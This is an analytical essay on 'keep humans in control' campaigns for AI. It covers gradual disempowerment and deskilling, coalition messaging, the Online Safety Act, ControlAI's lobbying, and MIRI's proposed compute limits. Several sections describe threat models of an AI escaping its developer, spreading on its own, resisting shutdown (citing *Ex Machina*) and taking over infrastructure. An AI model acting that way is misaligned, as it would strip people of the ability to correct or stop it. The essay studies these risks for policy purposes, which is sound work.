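Hendrycks and colleagues, like Kulveit and colleagues, begin with companies that have to use AI to keep up with their competitors. AI-run operations then move so fast that only more AI can keep up with them. Eventually essential infrastructure cannot work without AI, and people no longer have the skills to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the situation to an electricity grid, which a country could switch off only by doing itself immense harm. Armed forces are in a similar position because a military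 without AI would lose to one that had it. People lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", and they may still have a working off-switch when using it would do too much harm.

### Losing control without an AI gaining it

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as setting and achieving goals, which gives the continuity view a definition that covers both small and large losses. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who controls his crop and has an excellent harvest, but goes hungry because he cannot cook. People might likewise fail to get what they need even if they control their AI systems. They might also get what they need without directly controlling every system.

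People can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, AI makes it easy to fabricate evidence, but checking whether evidence is real is still hard. A court that receives more fabricated documents than it can check may no longer be able to establish the facts of a case, even though no AI is making its decisions or trying to influence them.

Chin and colleagues apply the definition to individuals, to organised groups such as companies and governments, and to humanity as a whole. They describe humanity's loss of control partly as an accumulation of "local (and often rational) delegations" by individuals and groups, and link this to gradual disempowerment. They also argue that small losses might combine if people and institutions all rely on a few similar models. Societies have been resilient because different people and institutions make different mistakes, but those that rely on similar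 models will tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces in late 2025.

A definition this wide makes the shared phrase correct as a description, but it does not show that a caseworker's loss of control leads to a civilisation's, which the continuity view requires.

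### One benefits office

Suppose a city's benefits office buys a model that scores claims for possible fraud. Caseworkers still investigate the claims themselves, and the score mainly changes which ones they look at first. If the model is biased against some group, experienced staff have a fair chance of noticing, because they know what an honest claim looks like. The office can also cancel the contract without much trouble.

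Serious harm is already possible at this point. Chin and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag "high-risk" applicants. The AI discriminated against some groups, and the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The loss of control was severe for those families, but the country could still recognise what had happened and stop it.

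The office then reorganises itself around the model. It handles more claims with fewer people, its experienced caseworkers leave, and their replacements never learn to assess a file unaided. The rules still say that a person makes the decision, but that person can no longer tell a good recommendation from a bad one. (How often human overseers catch errors even when they have the skill is a separate problem.)

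There is some evidence that people lose skills in this way. Chin and colleagues cite a study in which endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera, detected fewer growths after continuous use of AI. They also cite randomised trials in which people practised on problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On fractions, they then solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Doing badly just after losing an assistant is much less serious than a profession losing its skills, but the change is in the predicted direction. The benefits office could still go back, though it would now have to find people to train its staff.

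Next, the institutions that might have corrected the office start to rely on similar software. A family appeals against a refusal, but the tribunal receives so many AI-written submissions that it uses a model to summarise them. The mother applies for a job, and the employer's screening software treats the fraud accusation as a warning sign. Staff at the tribunal or the employer might once have spotted the office's mistake because they worked independently. Now all three institutions may be repeating one error, which looks like agreement to an outsider. The office, the tribunal and the employer must now all change their practices to correct it.

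Over the years, budgets and legal deadlines come to depend on software doing the work, and there are more claims and appeals than the remaining staff could process by hand. Parliament could still order the office to switch off the model, and the model would stop. But many families' payments would stop too, perhaps for months, and no government wants to be responsible for that. This is the dependence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Parliament can now reverse the policy only in name, just as the caseworker can reject a recommendation only in name.

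So far, the government still has a reason to want the system to treat people fairly, because claimants and their relatives pay taxes, staff public services and vote. That reason weakens if AI also does most of the work in the wider economy. Many more people then need benefits, and the government gets its revenue from a few companies. It could ignore claimants with few consequences for itself. Once the same has happened to taxation, policing, education and the media, there may be nobody with both the power and the motive to reverse it.

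Each change is plausible, and the early ones have real examples, but none of those examples goes through the whole sequence. The final change also has a separate cause, since the state became independent of its citizens' work because AI replaced labour throughout the economy, not because of the benefits model. The office might have unskilled caseworkers and a poor appeals system for decades without human self-government coming close to ending.

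### Why small losses may stay small

Chin and colleagues themselves say that a lower-level loss of control does not have to spread. Whether a small failure becomes a large one depends on the backups in place. They point out that the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg ruptured five. Even then, a prompt evacuation with enough lifeboats would probably have saved the passengers.

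Klarna, a payments company, is a more recent example. In 2024 it reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 agents, and the company reduced its workforce. Service got worse, especially in unusual cases. By 2025 Klarna had admitted that it had gone too far and was hiring people again. It could do this because the decline was noticeable and there were still people to hire. Losing a skill is also sometimes harmless. Most people can't light a fire by rubbing sticks together, and they don't need to while they can buy matches.

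Chin and colleagues therefore advise managers to give AI more responsibility gradually, as they would an employee, and to take some away when it does worse than the people it replaced. The benefits office would need to keep enough skilled caseworkers to make the comparison.

Societies may also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. In his view, they imagine a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although movements and conflicts have often changed how people used a technology. People also respond to what they expect, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause an abrupt social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

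The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and argue that pressure from each institution would undermine resistance in the others. They also warn that a state with AI-run policing and surveillance could predict unrest and shut it down, leaving protest with little effect. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but she also describes resistance failing when citizens object to surveillance and governments respond with more of it. But the campaigns for human control have started while people can still vote, strike and protest, which makes an unnoticed slide into disempowerment less likely. This does not guarantee a good outcome, since the upheaval Jedlička describes could include major social conflict.

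### Sudden takeover

A more serious difficulty for the continuity view is that a catastrophe could happen without any of these steps. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two faster routes in the same chapter where they discuss the erosion of control. In one, somebody deliberately releases a capable AI agent without safeguards and tells it to survive and spread. In the other, a developer automates its own AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and safeguards might not keep up, which could result in a system that nobody was able to correct.

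Either could happen in a country where skilled caseworkers carefully check every benefit claim. Stronger security at the laboratory, more reliable alignment, or a decision not to build the system might help. A better appeals process would not, because an AI that has escaped from its developer does not need a benefits office's approval to act.

Other researchers treat the two dangers separately. Kulveit and colleagues contrast gradual disempowerment with misaligned AI breaking free of human control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as two different catastrophic risks. The leading AI companies' capability tests typically cover sudden loss of control, cyberattacks, and weapons such as engineered pathogens. A company could therefore pass every such test while its products contributed to gradual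 disempowerment.

Someone who holds the continuity view can reply that everyday delegation makes a sudden takeover easier, because a hostile AI could do more damage where software already runs the factories, power stations and payment systems. Kasirzadeh assumes in her account of decisive catastrophe that a superintelligence has extensive connections to modern infrastructure, which let its effects spread quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one hacking humanoid robots that companies had put into warehouses and homes. People who could still run a hospital or a grid without AI would be better able to resist.

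Competition is also a cause of both dangers. The benefits office cuts back on checking because it is under pressure to process claims cheaply. A government in an AI race may cut back on safety because it fears a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials might accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

This reply shows that the dangers overlap, but a sudden takeover could still happen in a society that had delegated very little. In the robot scenario, the AI uses robots to spread biological weapons, which would require access to some machines but not a population that had forgotten how to govern itself. Restoring caseworkers' skills might make a country slightly more resilient, but it would do nothing to stop a laboratory from creating such a system.

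Everyday oversight would not be enough to stop a gradual loss of control either. Kulveit and colleagues recommend mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI's influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps". Oversight costs money, so companies have an incentive to get round it, and countries that do without it may become richer and more powerful. Skilled caseworkers and an independent tribunal could keep the benefits system correctable for longer, but they would not change where the state gets its revenue.

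The continuity view therefore covers catastrophic risks in which many institutions give up control, or become fragile, before the disaster. These include gradual disempowerment, the erosion of control and much of Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. The view does not cover a sudden takeover that could happen without these earlier changes. It also leaves out most deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a pathogen, because the people causing the harm control the AI throughout.

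The part it does cover still matters. As the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, other dangers could strike earlier and faster, but a world that survived them would still face this one. Kasirzadeh, who wants to bring research on present harms and existential risk together, recommends different institutions for the two routes. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do to spot threats to the whole banking system. For decisive risk, she proposes central control of advanced AI development, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. The benefits office example is a good argument for the network, but a campaigner who also wants the central controls has to argue for them separately.

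## The view that a broad phrase brings in supporters

Someone can accept that a badly run benefits office and a sudden AI takeover are separate problems and still want one slogan for both. On this view, "keep humans in control" is useful because it attracts enough supporters to change the law. A teacher and an AI safety researcher may mean different things by it, but a politician will notice that both support it.

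The number of supporters matters because few people treat AI as a priority. Most people favour strong rules for AI, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that they rank it below war, climate change and unemployment when asked which problems are most important. When the public cares little about an issue, lobbyists and officials mostly settle it among themselves.

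### Agreeing without meaning the same thing

Eisenberg, a communication researcher, defended strategic ambiguity in 1984, when most people in his field encouraged organisations to be clear. He argued that members of an organisation have several, often conflicting goals, and that vague language can help them work together anyway. It promotes what he called "unified diversity", in which people share an abstract goal but keep their own versions of it. It makes change easier, because people can revise what the goal means without giving it up. It also protects those who already have power or a good reputation, since listeners interpret their vague statements generously. That last effect is a risk for campaigners, because an AI company can endorse human control as easily as a trade union can.

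Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010), in *Strategic ambiguity as a rhetorical resource for enabling multiple interests*, followed a British business school for three years after it adopted "internationalization" as a goal. Groups of staff interpreted the word to suit themselves but also accommodated the wider school's interests. They acted together without ever agreeing on a common interest, and Jarzabkowski and colleagues describe the joint action as "at least of a temporary nature".

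In 2016 the political scientists Béland and Cox made a similar argument about government policy. They call an idea a coalition magnet if it is open enough to attract groups with different interests and if powerful people use it to build an alliance. Their examples are sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity.

A phrase needs more than an open meaning to bring in supporters. According to the theory that *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change* (Mohun Himmelweit and Lee, 2022) summarises, "policy entrepreneurs", the people or organisations promoting a solution, have to present the idea in a new way and show different groups what it offers them. Influential figures in the policy process then have to take it up, which makes it respectable. The idea must also unite people who used to disagree, or interest people who previously had no view. The Future of Life Institute did much of what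 a policy entrepreneur does when it brought trade unionists and conservative academics together to write the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It still needs lawmakers who will support the programme as well as the phrase.

Mohun Himmelweit and Lee used the theory to explain why some countries expanded childcare for young children more than others. Reformers in Germany and South Korea presented childcare as the answer to several threats to the country's economic and social future, and won over some conservatives who might have opposed it. In Korea, the share of children under three in childcare rose from 38% in 2010 to 63% in 2018. English reformers also gave several reasons but never joined them into one large problem, and England's share barely changed, from 37% in 2005 to 38% in 2017. Japan fits the theory less well. Reformers there talked mainly about the low birth rate, yet Japan's share doubled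 from 16% to 32% between 2005 and 2018, not far behind Germany's rise from 17% to 38%. Japan did, however, spend less on each child.

Supporters of these reforms all wanted childcare, though for different reasons. "Keep humans in control" doesn't specify a policy measure or a reason for wanting one. Team Human is therefore more like the childcare campaigns than Ekō is, because it gathers many complaints about AI behind a single request for a slowdown, while Ekō's petition asks for AI that people can understand and override.

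A phrase that doesn't specify a policy measure can sometimes win support too. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello's *Policy change and the persuasive potential of polysemic ideas* compares two phrases that the European Commission used to win over member states. One of them, "Europe of Knowledge", helped persuade them to coordinate their education policies from 2000 onwards. Germany and France connected it with youth unemployment, Finland with technology jobs, and Greece with social cohesion, among other things. Because the coordination was voluntary, each country could act on its own interpretation.

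"Solidarity", the Commission's phrase for asylum policy, was popular until governments had to decide who would take in refugees. After more than a million people arrived in 2015, southern states wanted other countries to be required to take some of them. Eastern states wanted help with preventing arrivals and returning people quickly, and northern states would consider relocation only if the southern ones enforced existing rules. Negotiations on reform repeatedly stalled. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello attribute the difference to trust and to whether governments thought they would all benefit, though they offer the two cases as illustrations, not as a test.

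Hospitals, schools and employers can each adopt their own form of human oversight of AI, much as governments set their own education policies. A ban on superintelligence is more like relocating refugees, because it has to bind everyone and would place a heavy burden on some of them. A coalition that has agreed only on the phrase "keeping humans in control" has not yet had to make that kind of decision.

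### Why start with nearby harms

Trippenbach and colleagues want policies that reduce catastrophic risk, but they think talking about extinction is a poor way to get them. They name three psychological barriers.

One argument for a broad phrase is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. The boldness of a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may get their attention but also lead them to dismiss it.

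People also underestimate exponential growth. In the old chessboard story, a ruler agrees to put one grain on the first square, two on the next, four on the one after, and so on, without realising that he has promised more grain than he could ever find. Even highly educated people make this mistake, including those who know about it. Many forecasts of an AI takeover assume that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate, so they feel unrealistic to most people.

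The remaining barrier is that nobody can yet relate an AI takeover to their own life, and people engage with and remember information more easily when they can do so (the self-reference effect). Films such as *The Terminator* help people picture a takeover, but they also make it look like fiction.

Nuclear war seems to be a counterexample. It is also deadly and hard to imagine, yet the 1983 television film *The Day After* affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This explains why viewers could relate to the film, but not why such a vivid reminder of death didn't put them off.

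The barriers come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the barriers apply to AI. Extinction did worst of the six themes in their own message test, but that result does not show why. People may think that extinction is unlikely, as several polls cited in the paper suggest. Starting with a different subject may help a campaign if extinction frightens people away, but if people have understood the argument and don't believe it, somebody will still have to convince them later.

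A campaign about nearby harms has a psychological advantage, because parents can easily imagine a chatbot hurting their child. Trippenbach and colleagues report that hardly anyone searched online for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. Search data are volatile, though, and a brief rise in searches doesn't show that a movement is forming. The researchers' focus groups support a phrase about control more directly. Some professionals who worried mainly about their jobs described AI as part of a wider loss of control, so they might respond to the phrase even if they had never thought about superintelligence.

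Supporters of this view hope that such worries will combine into a single cause, as air quality, biodiversity and energy security came to be grouped as "the environment". Similarly, anger about chatbots' effects on children might lead a government to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later build on these rules to deal with more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues call the environmental comparison "a heuristic, not a prediction" and admit that politicians might stop at age restrictions on chatbots.

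### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Some people who favour this approach see a precedent in Britain's Online Safety Act. In their account, a girl's death drew attention to posts about self-harm, the inquest shifted the blame from the posts to the platforms that had promoted them, and the resulting law covered far more than self-harm. As they see it, a harm close to people's lives first won their support, and their demands widened afterwards.

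The main facts are correct. Molly Russell was 14 when she died in November 2017, after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm, depression and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. In September 2022 the coroner ruled that Molly, who was depressed, had died by harming herself, and he also blamed "the negative effects of online content" (Parenting for a Digital Future, 2022). He found that the material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way" (RTÉ, 2022).

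Two weeks later the coroner asked the government to consider an independent regulator and a law to protect children, as the family's solicitors, Leigh Day, describe in *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022). His report also suggested age verification and separate platforms for adults and children, according to the campaign group Clean Up The Internet. The Act became law in October 2023, and the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces it.

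The order of events gives the argument less support. The government published a consultation paper on internet safety in October 2017, a month before Molly died. It introduced the Online Safety Bill in March 2022, six months before the inquest ended, and the Bill already made Ofcom the regulator. Parenting for a Digital Future reports that public outcry over her death had led Instagram and other platforms to make changes before the inquest. Her case probably made it harder for ministers to abandon or weaken the Bill, but it did not start the process, and the inquest did not turn a narrow proposal into a broad one.

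After the inquest, ministers narrowed the Bill in one respect. In November 2022 they removed platforms' duties to deal with material that was legal but harmful to adults. They kept the protections for children, whom the public cared about most.

The Act is better evidence that strong public feeling can keep a law in force. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but the government refused and has since extended it to AI chatbots. That is a small extension, because chatbots are another product that can harm a child. It gives Ofcom no power to stop a laboratory from training a system that nobody can control. Age checks, one of the Act's best-known requirements, also closely resemble the age restrictions that Trippenbach and colleagues fear politicians would settle for.

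### From nearby harms to catastrophic risk

A broad phrase can reduce catastrophic risk only if the people it attracts stay after they have won something. A father who joined because of chatbots may feel he is done once his daughter's school and phone are safer. The business school's staff kept their separate interests throughout, and a coalition whose members do the same could break up over a government's first good offer.

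Supporters who stay also have to be taught about the larger danger, as Humans in Control tries to do with its volunteers, and come to believe in it. Joining a campaign about children does not make people less reluctant to think about death or better at imagining exponential growth, so these barriers, if they exist, will remain. But supporters may listen more patiently to someone who has already helped with a problem of theirs.

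Finally, they have to back measures aimed at the catastrophe, even when they have to give something up to do so. They can easily agree that superintelligence should stay under human control, but a coalition that has half an hour with a senator will find it harder to use that time on a superintelligence treaty when a child-safety bill is about to come to a vote.

Shared rules would require less of supporters. If parents' anger produced a strong system of testing and audits, that system could help with catastrophic risk even if the parents never thought about it. But this depends on what the law requires auditors to look for. A test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm does not show whether a model could escape from its developer, and parents have no particular reason to insist on a test for escape. Someone who cares about catastrophic risk would have to take part when officials write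 the rules.

### The charge of opportunism

When campaigners choose a message because it attracts people, others may suspect that they do not mean it. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a 2026 letter, the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. He objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. A large British study had found that extinction largely failed as a message, while warfare and the environment did better, and Ng expected a flood of arguments on those two subjects.

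Ng calls AI-enabled warfare alarming and agrees that job losses, children's welfare and the environment deserve serious attention, but he worries that one-sided messages produce bad laws. He compares these messages to the fear of nuclear power, which he says was encouraged by oil companies and led to millions of early deaths from air pollution. When he hears an argument against AI, he considers its merits but also asks whether its supporters are consistent or "just promoting whatever concerns they think will sway the public".

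The coalition could reply that its members hold these concerns sincerely. The American Federation of Teachers' concern for children did not come from a poll, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center was working on surveillance long before anyone tested messages about AI. The actors' union has an obvious interest in whether studios can replace its members. A coalition magnet is supposed to bring in groups with their own grievances, as the Declaration did.

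The reply succeeds for those groups, but it is weaker for organisations that were founded to prevent catastrophe and later began working on scams or harms to children. They may care about these issues too, and it isn't dishonest to open with the concern a listener is most likely to share. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may mention the cost of cigarettes before lung cancer. But the doctor has to be right about the cost and shouldn't hide the reason for bringing it up.

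Some advice to campaigners falls short of the first of these standards. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that a vivid case such as Adam Raine's leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They then recommend using such stories to make AI a political priority, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that followed this advice without saying how often the harm occurs would deserve Ng's criticism, even if it sincerely cared about the victims. So would a group that fears extinction and repeats claims about data centres' water use without checking them.

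The other standard is openness about the larger aim. Team Human meets it better than Ekō's shorter petitions do, because its signers can see the main demand. Ng's suspicion is more reasonable when people could sign without learning what the organisers most want.

The reply about sincerity also raises a problem for the strategy. If the teachers' union joined because it cares about children, it has little reason to keep campaigning once it wins rules that protect them. To keep the union campaigning for limits on superintelligence, advocates will have to persuade its members that superintelligence is dangerous, which is the argument the broad phrase was meant to postpone.

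## The view that catastrophic risk drops out of a broad phrase

Some people who prioritise catastrophic risk worry that a campaign that postpones the argument about superintelligence will never have it. By the time the organisers want to raise it, lawmakers may have passed rules that satisfy most of the campaign's supporters but do nothing about the larger danger.

The argument is about a specific claim, that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, explain the reasons for it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. They run an automated training process that sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and those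 numbers determine what the model does. Nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or adjust the numbers by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers still struggle with easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking a model into giving answers it should refuse. Scher and colleagues conclude that companies are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence.

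If they are right, "keep humans in control" means very different things for a benefits office and for superintelligence. The office can regain control through ordinary administrative changes. Superintelligence has no equivalent remedy, so keeping control of it would mean not building it. Someone who has never heard the claim has no reason to draw that conclusion, and may well assume that engineers have a method for controlling it and that the law only needs to make companies use it.

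The claim also affects whether countries have a reason to cooperate. A government that thinks it can control a superintelligence may want to build one before its rivals do, and could describe this as keeping humans in control. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology "that no one can control", so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it. That argument works only on governments that believe control is impossible.

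### Four ways to lose the danger

Lawmakers may respond to a demand for human control with the easiest measure that fits the phrase. For automated decisions, that could be a reviewer who signs off each case, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. For more powerful AI, it could be an off-switch. In March 2026 a cross-party group of British MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as a threat of large-scale damage to critical infrastructure. This power could help if officials noticed a dangerous system in time and it was running in Britain. It would not stop a company from training a superintelligence or shut down copies in other countries. In a House of Lords debate in January, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer recalled the film *Ex Machina*, in which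 the AI prevents people from switching it off.

The amendment's supporters did consider catastrophic risk. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, worked on the amendment with the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The amendment would have put a definition of superintelligence into British law, possibly for the first time anywhere. ControlAI later drafted a ban as well, but a government could accept the off-switch without the ban.

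A coalition may also split when someone proposes a specific measure. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". In September 2026 Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligent AI that threatened developers with 20 years in prison, according to TechSpot's *New Bernie Sanders bill would ban superintelligent AI* (2026). A conservative could agree with Sanders that humans should be in charge and still oppose giving the government the power to enforce such a ban. Governments also have trouble agreeing internally. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported in October that British ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

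Opponents of a measure can adopt its supporters' words. Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not back the bill, though it was considering narrower action on national security. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that countries should urgently agree on one basic rule, that people must "always retain control over AI systems".

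*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to agree to. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. None of these is a ban, although a strict reading of the first would rule out superintelligence until somebody had learned to control it. Burnham did not propose that developers prove they can control it before they start training, so AI companies, which also say they want humans in control, could accept that guardrail and continue their work.

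The public may never hear that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. The day before Burnham spoke, the AI Security Institute (2026), the government body that tests advanced models, sent him a letter about the risks. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's leaders as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They were describing AI models in general, including those that people already use. The government's announcement instead warned of a future tipping point, when people might be unable to guarantee control over AI that improved itself. A reader of the announcement would not learn that nobody knows how to guarantee the first guardrail.

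Burnham was open about the problem. He had the letter published, and he told the committee that the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. In framing terms, his diagnosis still included catastrophe, but his remedy largely left it out. Ekō's shortest petition is more vulnerable to this criticism because it mentions superintelligence in neither its diagnosis nor its remedy.

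### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI raises extinction risk with politicians from the start. In the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, describes briefing lawmakers "without mincing words". The British campaign began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. About three advisers write to politicians who have never heard of them, brief those who agree to meet, and ask them to support a statement publicly. They then encourage those who do to speak, organise debates and propose laws.

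By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 supporters, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign agreed to after a meeting. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* also puts British support at "over 125" lawmakers, and reports briefings with more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany.

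The analysis compares this favourably with other campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, gained the support of 246 MPs and peers in five and a half years, or about 45 a year. Counting only Westminster, ControlAI gained about 70 a year, although few politicians had heard of its subject. The analysis discloses that its writers belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and that ControlAI commented on a draft. The conversion rate is also hard to generalise, because politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the argument than those who decline. And ControlAI didn't try a broad message about human control on a similar group, so nobody knows whether that would have done better or worse.

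The text that British politicians sign is milder than the briefings. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company leaders consider extinction a global priority, and says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It then asks for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but not for a ban, and does not mention that nobody knows how to control superintelligence. A politician could sign it and later support only licensing and safety tests.

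The number who supported a ban when one was proposed is therefore more informative. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham on 11 September 2026 in support of Sobel's bill. They included 15 former ministers and politicians from several parties. The two groups do not overlap completely, but several prominent supporters of the vaguer statement also signed the letter, including Labour's John McDonnell and the Conservative Zac Goldsmith. So at least some politicians who had signed the vaguer statement were willing to ask for something specific.

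ControlAI asks for more at the outset in its *Campaign Statement* for Canada, whose supporters want their country to negotiate an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports briefing more than 135 Canadian lawmakers since July 2025, for at least half an hour each, and over 40 parliamentarians now support the statement. The ratio of supporters to briefings is lower than in Britain, perhaps because a ban is harder to support. But the statement became public only in June, and one MP signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois's MPs, so the total does not show how many people the briefings persuaded.

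British supporters have secured two debates in the Lords. In the January debate, the peer who mentioned *Ex Machina* asked the government to recognise the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and seek an international ban. The emergency shutdown amendment followed in March, then the bill and the letter in September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

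The letter also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. He has since promised to seek one based on his four guardrails rather than a ban. It is unclear how much credit ControlAI deserves. The group had briefed the prime minister's office by May, but Burnham did not become prime minister until July, and he attributed his concern to the AI Security Institute and conversations with the heads of AI companies.

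This history counts against the view that only broad phrases lead to the danger being dropped. ControlAI warned of extinction and called for a ban, and the government responded with guardrails. Even a straightforward request can become vaguer as other people repeat it. The day after the letter, IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) called the proposed ban a "kill switch" in its headline and "international safeguards" in its summary. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records an exchange in which a peer asked what powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI. The minister replied that the possibility "must be taken seriously" and then pointed to existing regulation. ControlAI and the peer were both direct, but the government's answers committed it to little. The direct approach did leave campaigners with a bill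 and a letter that they can compare with whatever the government offers.

### MIRI and PauseAI

Scher and colleagues' proposal shows how much a strict version of keeping control would require. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, possibly for decades. Members would ban new training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a common measure of a model's scale, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones.

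To enforce this, the coalition would track AI chips, as Team Human also proposes. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict some research, because better algorithms could let people train more dangerous models without exceeding the limit. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would sacrifice useful technology, make the United States give up its lead, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. Signing a petition for "meaningful human control" does not mean agreeing to any of these drawbacks.

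MIRI is equally plain about why it wants a halt. Scher and colleagues start from the argument of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. But their case doesn't require that certainty. They note that many experts put the chance at around 10%, and argue that this is already unacceptable, since governments take strict precautions against much smaller dangers in industries such as nuclear power.

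They also allow for supporters with other motives. A halt could reduce mass unemployment, misuse and international instability, so people who aren't worried about misaligned AI might still back it. The coalition can therefore be broad, provided everyone in it knows that they are asking for a halt. Team Human already works in a similar way.

PauseAI, a protest movement founded in 2023, is named after its remedy. A government could hardly claim to have paused AI by giving caseworkers a veto. But the name doesn't include the reason a pause is necessary, so members still have to make the argument about extinction.

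People in AI safety disagree about how forthright to be. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. He was criticising timid proposals in general, not the Pro-Human AI Declaration or Team Human. Humans in Control's worry about which policies its own volunteers will choose is closer to the objection that catastrophic risk drops out of a broad phrase.

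ControlAI and PauseAI have both taken part in the broad campaigns. Both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which includes a conditional ban on superintelligence. They would have had more reason to object to a petition without the ban.

### Direct messages for lawmakers, broad ones for the public

One reply to the critics is that both kinds of message are useful because they suit different people. A lawmaker can spend half an hour with ControlAI, question the evidence and introduce a bill, while someone looking at a petition may give it only a few seconds. On this view, direct campaigns can persuade politicians to propose a ban on superintelligence, and broad campaigns show those politicians that voters care about AI.

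Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, another campaign in lgonza's comparison, shows how this might work. Starting in 2005, it brought together more than 100 organisations and got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. Britain passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. But the campaign asked for a specific law. The shorter petitions for human control do not mention one, so a politician who receives them may not connect them with Sobel's bill.

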